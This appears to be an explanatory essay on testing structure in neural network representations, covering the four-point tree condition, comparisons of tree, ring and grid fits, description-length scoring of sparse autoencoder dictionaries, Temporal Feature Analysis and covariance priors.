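In a tree, the two largest sums must be equal. If the animals are at one end of an inner branch and the plants are at the other, pairing each animal with a plant means crossing that branch twice, whichever plant goes with which animal, so those two sums are the same. Pairing the animals together and the plants together avoids the inner branch, so that sum is smaller by twice the branch's length. Roch (2012) states the general theorem in *Tree metrics* that a table of distances fits a tree exactly if and only if every set of four items meets this condition. The four concepts fail it because their two largest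 sums are 4 and 2.

With squared distances, the condition also has a simple geometric meaning. Expanding the squares gives

(mouse–oak + elephant–daisy) − (mouse–daisy + elephant–oak) = 2 × (elephant − mouse) · (oak − daisy)

where the right-hand side uses the concepts' vectors. The tree of animals and plants therefore requires the direction from small to large animals to be perpendicular to the direction from small to large plants. In the example the two directions are the same, so the dot product is 1 and the gap is 2.

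The condition can also hold for trivial reasons. Unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so four random words will nearly satisfy it. Their three sums will be about equal, which corresponds to a tree whose inner branch has zero length. An analyst should therefore check that the smallest sum is clearly below the other two.

### What noise does to the condition

Measured distances almost never satisfy the condition exactly. Suppose each of the six distances has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between two sums involves four distances, so its error has a standard deviation of 0.2. A gap of 2 is then far too large to be noise, but a gap of 0.3 could easily occur even if the true distances fit a tree. If the errors are ten times larger, even a gap of 2 is inconclusive.

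Biologists face the same problem when they reconstruct evolutionary trees from DNA. Huson and Steel (2004), in *Distances that Perfectly Mislead*, describe a score for how closely the distances among four species fit a tree. The distances among any four species fit a rectangle with a species attached to each corner. The rectangle has a short side S and a long side L, and S is zero only if the distances fit a tree. The score is 1 − S/L. Four species can be split into two pairs in three ways, and adding the distances within the two pairs gives one sum for each way. S is half the gap between the two largest sums, and L is half the gap between the largest and the smallest. For the mouse, elephant, daisy and oak, both sides are 1, so the score is 0.

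The average score under chance is 0.5, because if the three sums differ only by independent noise, the middle one is as likely to lie near the top as near the bottom. Huson and Steel simulated DNA evolving along a known tree and measured distances with a suitable correction for repeated mutations. When the analysis recovered the right tree, the mean score was 0.62 with 100 DNA sites and 0.95 with 100,000. A real tree can therefore score only slightly above chance when data are limited. Similarly, *Why neighbor-joining works* describes a standard tree-building algorithm that often finds the right tree even though real distances rarely come close to fitting a tree perfectly.

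A structure that fits well can also be wrong. When Huson and Steel skipped the correction and just counted the sites at which two species differed, 100,000 sites gave the wrong tree every time, with a mean score of 0.92. More data made the wrong tree look more certain because the error came from the distance measure.

The distance measure matters just as much for activations. Suppose a difference in size adds only 0.1 to the squared distance between concepts, instead of 1. The three sums become 0.2, 2.0 and 2.2, and the score rises from 0 to 0.9. The network still represents two independent attributes, but the weaker one now looks like a subdivision of the stronger one. Rescaling the activations, as whitening does, can therefore change whether they appear to form a tree. An analyst should choose the distance measure before looking at the result and report whether other reasonable choices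 change it.

### Scoring trees, rings, chains and grids

The four-point condition tests only for a tree. To compare structures, an analyst can fit each one to the same distances. In the next table, the tree has one length for its outer branches and one for its inner branch, and the grid has one length for each attribute. Each entry is the total squared error over the six distances.

| Distances | Best tree | Best grid |
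|---|---|---|
| Two attributes: 1 for one difference, 2 for both | 1.00 | 0 |
| A true tree: 1 within each pair, 1.5 between pairs | 0 | 0.67 |

Clustering can return the same tree for both rows, whereas the comparison distinguishes them. But an analyst can't tell a grid from a ring using only four concepts, because four evenly spaced points on a circle are also the corners of a square. Adding medium-sized animals and plants would distinguish the grid from the ring. The choice of concepts therefore limits which structures an analyst can tell apart.

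Kemp and Tenenbaum (2008) developed a general version of this comparison in *The Discovery of Structural Form*. Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2016), in *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation*, summarise how it works. Rules define each form. In a ring, for example, every node has exactly two neighbours. The method assumes that neighbouring objects tend to have similar features, which gives a probability of the data for each possible structure. It multiplies this by a prior probability and selects the structure with the highest result:

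P(structure | data) is proportional to P(data | structure) × P(structure)

The method selected a tree for animals and a ring for colours. The tree is better evidence of how the activations are organised than a tree from a clustering program that always returns one, because the method could have selected a ring, a chain or a grid instead.

An analyst could apply this method to the average activations for a set of concepts, but it would probably overstate the probability of the best-scoring structure. The method treats each feature as independent evidence, and the coordinates of an activation, which would serve as the features, are usually correlated. Suppose each of 2,000 coordinates favours a tree over a grid by 0.01 in log-odds. If the coordinates were independent, the total would be 20, or odds of almost 500 million to one. If they contained only as much information as 100 independent coordinates,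 the total would be 1, or odds of less than three to one.

### Comparing dictionaries by description length

Distances between a few concepts don't show which of two whole dictionaries is better. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose comparing dictionaries by description length, which is the number of bits needed to send someone the activations. Among dictionaries with the same reconstruction error, they prefer the one with the shortest description. For a large data set the codes take up most of the message, and their length per token is at most about

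L0 × (B + log₂ of the number of latents)

where B is the number of bits for each strength. The logarithm is the cost of saying which latent is active. Greater sparsity lowers L0 but usually requires a larger dictionary, so the shortest description lies between the extremes.

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate this with an SAE for GPT-2 that has 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. With 7 bits per strength, it needs 1,405 bits per token, while sending the 768 coordinates directly takes 5,376. At the sparse extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. The paper puts this at 13,993 bits, but it multiplies the two terms in the brackets. Adding them, as the formula requires, gives about 2,006. The SAE still has the shortest code, although the comparison favours it somewhat because it reproduces only 93% of the variance.

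They then trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared the ones that had equal reconstruction error. The SAE that gave the shortest description had atoms that looked like pen strokes. Sparser SAEs had atoms that resembled whole digits, and denser ones had atoms that resembled small fragments of digits.

Description length can also penalize feature splitting. Suppose two features each occur on 10% of inputs, and an SAE could add a third latent for inputs that contain both. The extra latent always lowers L0. But if the features are independent, it raises the average number of bits needed to specify which latents are active from 0.938 to 0.954 per input. If they occur together on 8% of inputs, it lowers that number to 0.685, which justifies adding the latent.

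For hierarchies, the comparison is less informative than it seems, because the hierarchical code is always shorter. Ayonrinde and colleagues show this for a general concept and a special case, such as "dog" and "labrador". A conventional SAE, after absorption, has separate latents for "labrador" and "other dog". A hierarchical code first records whether there is a dog and, only if there is, whether it is a labrador. If 20% of inputs contain dogs and 30% of those dogs are labradors, the separate latents take 0.912 bits and the hierarchical code takes 0.898.

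That "always" is a warning sign, because the reduction in bits doesn't depend on labradors being dogs. Suppose 14% of inputs are in French, 6% are chess notation, and none are both. Encoding first whether an input is either one, and then which, also shortens the code from 0.912 to 0.898 bits. The separate latents need more bits because their code treats them as independent when they exclude each other. The reverse hierarchy, which checks for labradors first and for other dogs only if the answer is no, also takes 0.898 bits. A fair comparison would use a flat code that allows latents to exclude one another, and that code would be as short as the hierarchical one. Evidence for a shared parent then has to come from something else, such as a direction that both atoms contain.

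### Testing the assumption of independence over time

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana and colleagues first test the assumption that an SAE's codes are independent over time, then replace it. The SAE's loss treats every token alike, so using it also means assuming that the number of active latents follows the same distribution at every position in a text.

One test compared activations from two language models with a stationary surrogate, an artificial signal whose statistics stay the same throughout a sequence. The number of dimensions needed to describe the real activations rose steadily with position but stayed almost constant in the surrogate. The correlation between nearby activations also depended on position only in the real data. The SAE's assumption of stationarity is therefore wrong for these models, regardless of which method replaces the SAE.

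Lubana and colleagues' replacement, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation into two parts. An attention layer predicts one part from earlier tokens, and a sparse code describes whatever is new. Only the new part has to be independent over time. They trained this method and three ordinary SAEs on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B. The table shows the explained variance for each method.

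| Text | ReLU | TopK | BatchTopK | Temporal Feature Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Web pages | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Computer code | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The new method reconstructs activations only as well as BatchTopK does, so the argument for preferring it depends on what its two parts contain. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the predictable part scored 0.75 with the slowly changing component of the activations, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for the ordinary SAEs. In stories, the predictable part's codes were much more similar for two tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events. In conversations, the predictable part separated the user's text from the assistant's.

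Some of this follows from the design, because the predictable part is a weighted average over earlier tokens, and such averages change slowly whatever the network represents. A moving average of an ordinary SAE's codes would also be smooth. It would make neighbouring tokens look alike, and so tend to group tokens from the same event. Comparing the new method with this moving average would show how much the method adds.

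Another experiment gave Gemma a long list of words produced by a random walk on a graph, so each word could follow only its neighbours. The predictable part clearly reproduced the graph's layout, while the ordinary SAEs reproduced it only partly. Averaging could contribute to this result too, because recent words on a random walk tend to be neighbours. Traces of earlier states created a false ring in Jerpelea's experiment in a similar way. Lubana and colleagues got stronger evidence from an intervention. They replaced the representation of the last word with that of another word and checked whether Gemma's next prediction changed to match the graph. It did for four of the nine words when they used the predictable part, and for none when they used the other codes.

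The evidence against the old assumption is stronger than the evidence for the new one. Lubana and colleagues note that a single attention layer may favour some kinds of dependence over others, and that the new part of each activation may not be independent over time either.

### Priors on how latents vary together

A designer can also change what a method assumes about the correlation between latents on the same token. One approach replaces an SAE's L1 penalty with the prior term of a variational autoencoder. The designer can then write the assumption as a covariance matrix, which specifies how much each pair of latents varies together. The matrix might make all latents independent, divide them into correlated groups, or follow a tree. The designer can also fit the matrix to the data during training.

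This makes the prior explicit, but if the prior is Gaussian, the fit to the data can't show whether it is right. Suppose x = Dz plus noise of variance σ², and z has covariance Σ. The covariance of the activations is then

DΣDᵀ + σ²I

where Dᵀ is D with its rows and columns exchanged and I is the identity matrix. Replacing D with DΣ^(1/2), and Σ with I, leaves this unchanged. Since a Gaussian distribution depends only on its mean and covariance, the two models give every data set the same probability.

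For example, two orthogonal atoms whose latents have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 describe the same data as well as two atoms 37° apart whose latents are independent. An analyst who assumes correlated latents may conclude that the network's concepts are orthogonal, while one who assumes independence may conclude that they overlap. A particular encoder might reach one of these conclusions more easily because of how the encoder works, so its result wouldn't show which conclusion is correct.

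Adding sparsity can break the tie because it makes the distribution non-Gaussian. The versions should then have the same L0, since extra active latents could by themselves improve reconstruction.

### When the best structure is still wrong

A comparison can only choose among the structures the analyst includes. Suppose the log-probability of the data is −500 under a tree and −510 under a ring. With equal priors, the tree is about 22,000 times as probable as the ring, even if a structure nobody tried would have scored −300.

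Lake and colleagues object that Kemp and Tenenbaum's method considers only pure forms, such as trees. Animals form an evolutionary tree, but people also group them by habitat, size and whether they are predators or prey. Lake and colleagues' method considers every possible graph and favors those with fewer connections. On a table of 33 animals and 102 features, a method limited to pure forms had returned a tree, while theirs found a tree-like core with branches for insects, fish, birds and mammals, plus links between branches.

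The broader search is also biased. On artificial data, it recovered a planted ring and a planted tree in all ten runs and a grid in nine, but it never recovered a chain exactly. Merging the last two objects at each end of the chain removed a connection, so the wrong structure scored higher than the true one. The order along the rest of the chain was still correct.

An analyst can check whether the best-scoring structure is good enough by generating artificial activations from it and comparing them with the real ones. If the two largest pair sums differ by about 0.2 in activations generated from the best tree, but by 2 in the real activations, the tree is wrong even if it scored better than every rival.

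A structure can also fit well without the network using it. The text alone may produce the pattern, as word counts did in Gangloff's study of mathematical concepts. An intervention can test for use if the rival structures predict different outcomes. In the earlier example, an analyst could subtract the vector for "mouse" from the vector for "elephant" and add the difference to an activation for "daisy". The network should then treat the daisy as large if it uses one direction for size, but the change should have little effect on the size it represents if it has separate directions for large animals and large plants. This test also avoids the problem with flexible maps, because the analyst computes the vector from the animals alone and fits nothing to the plants.
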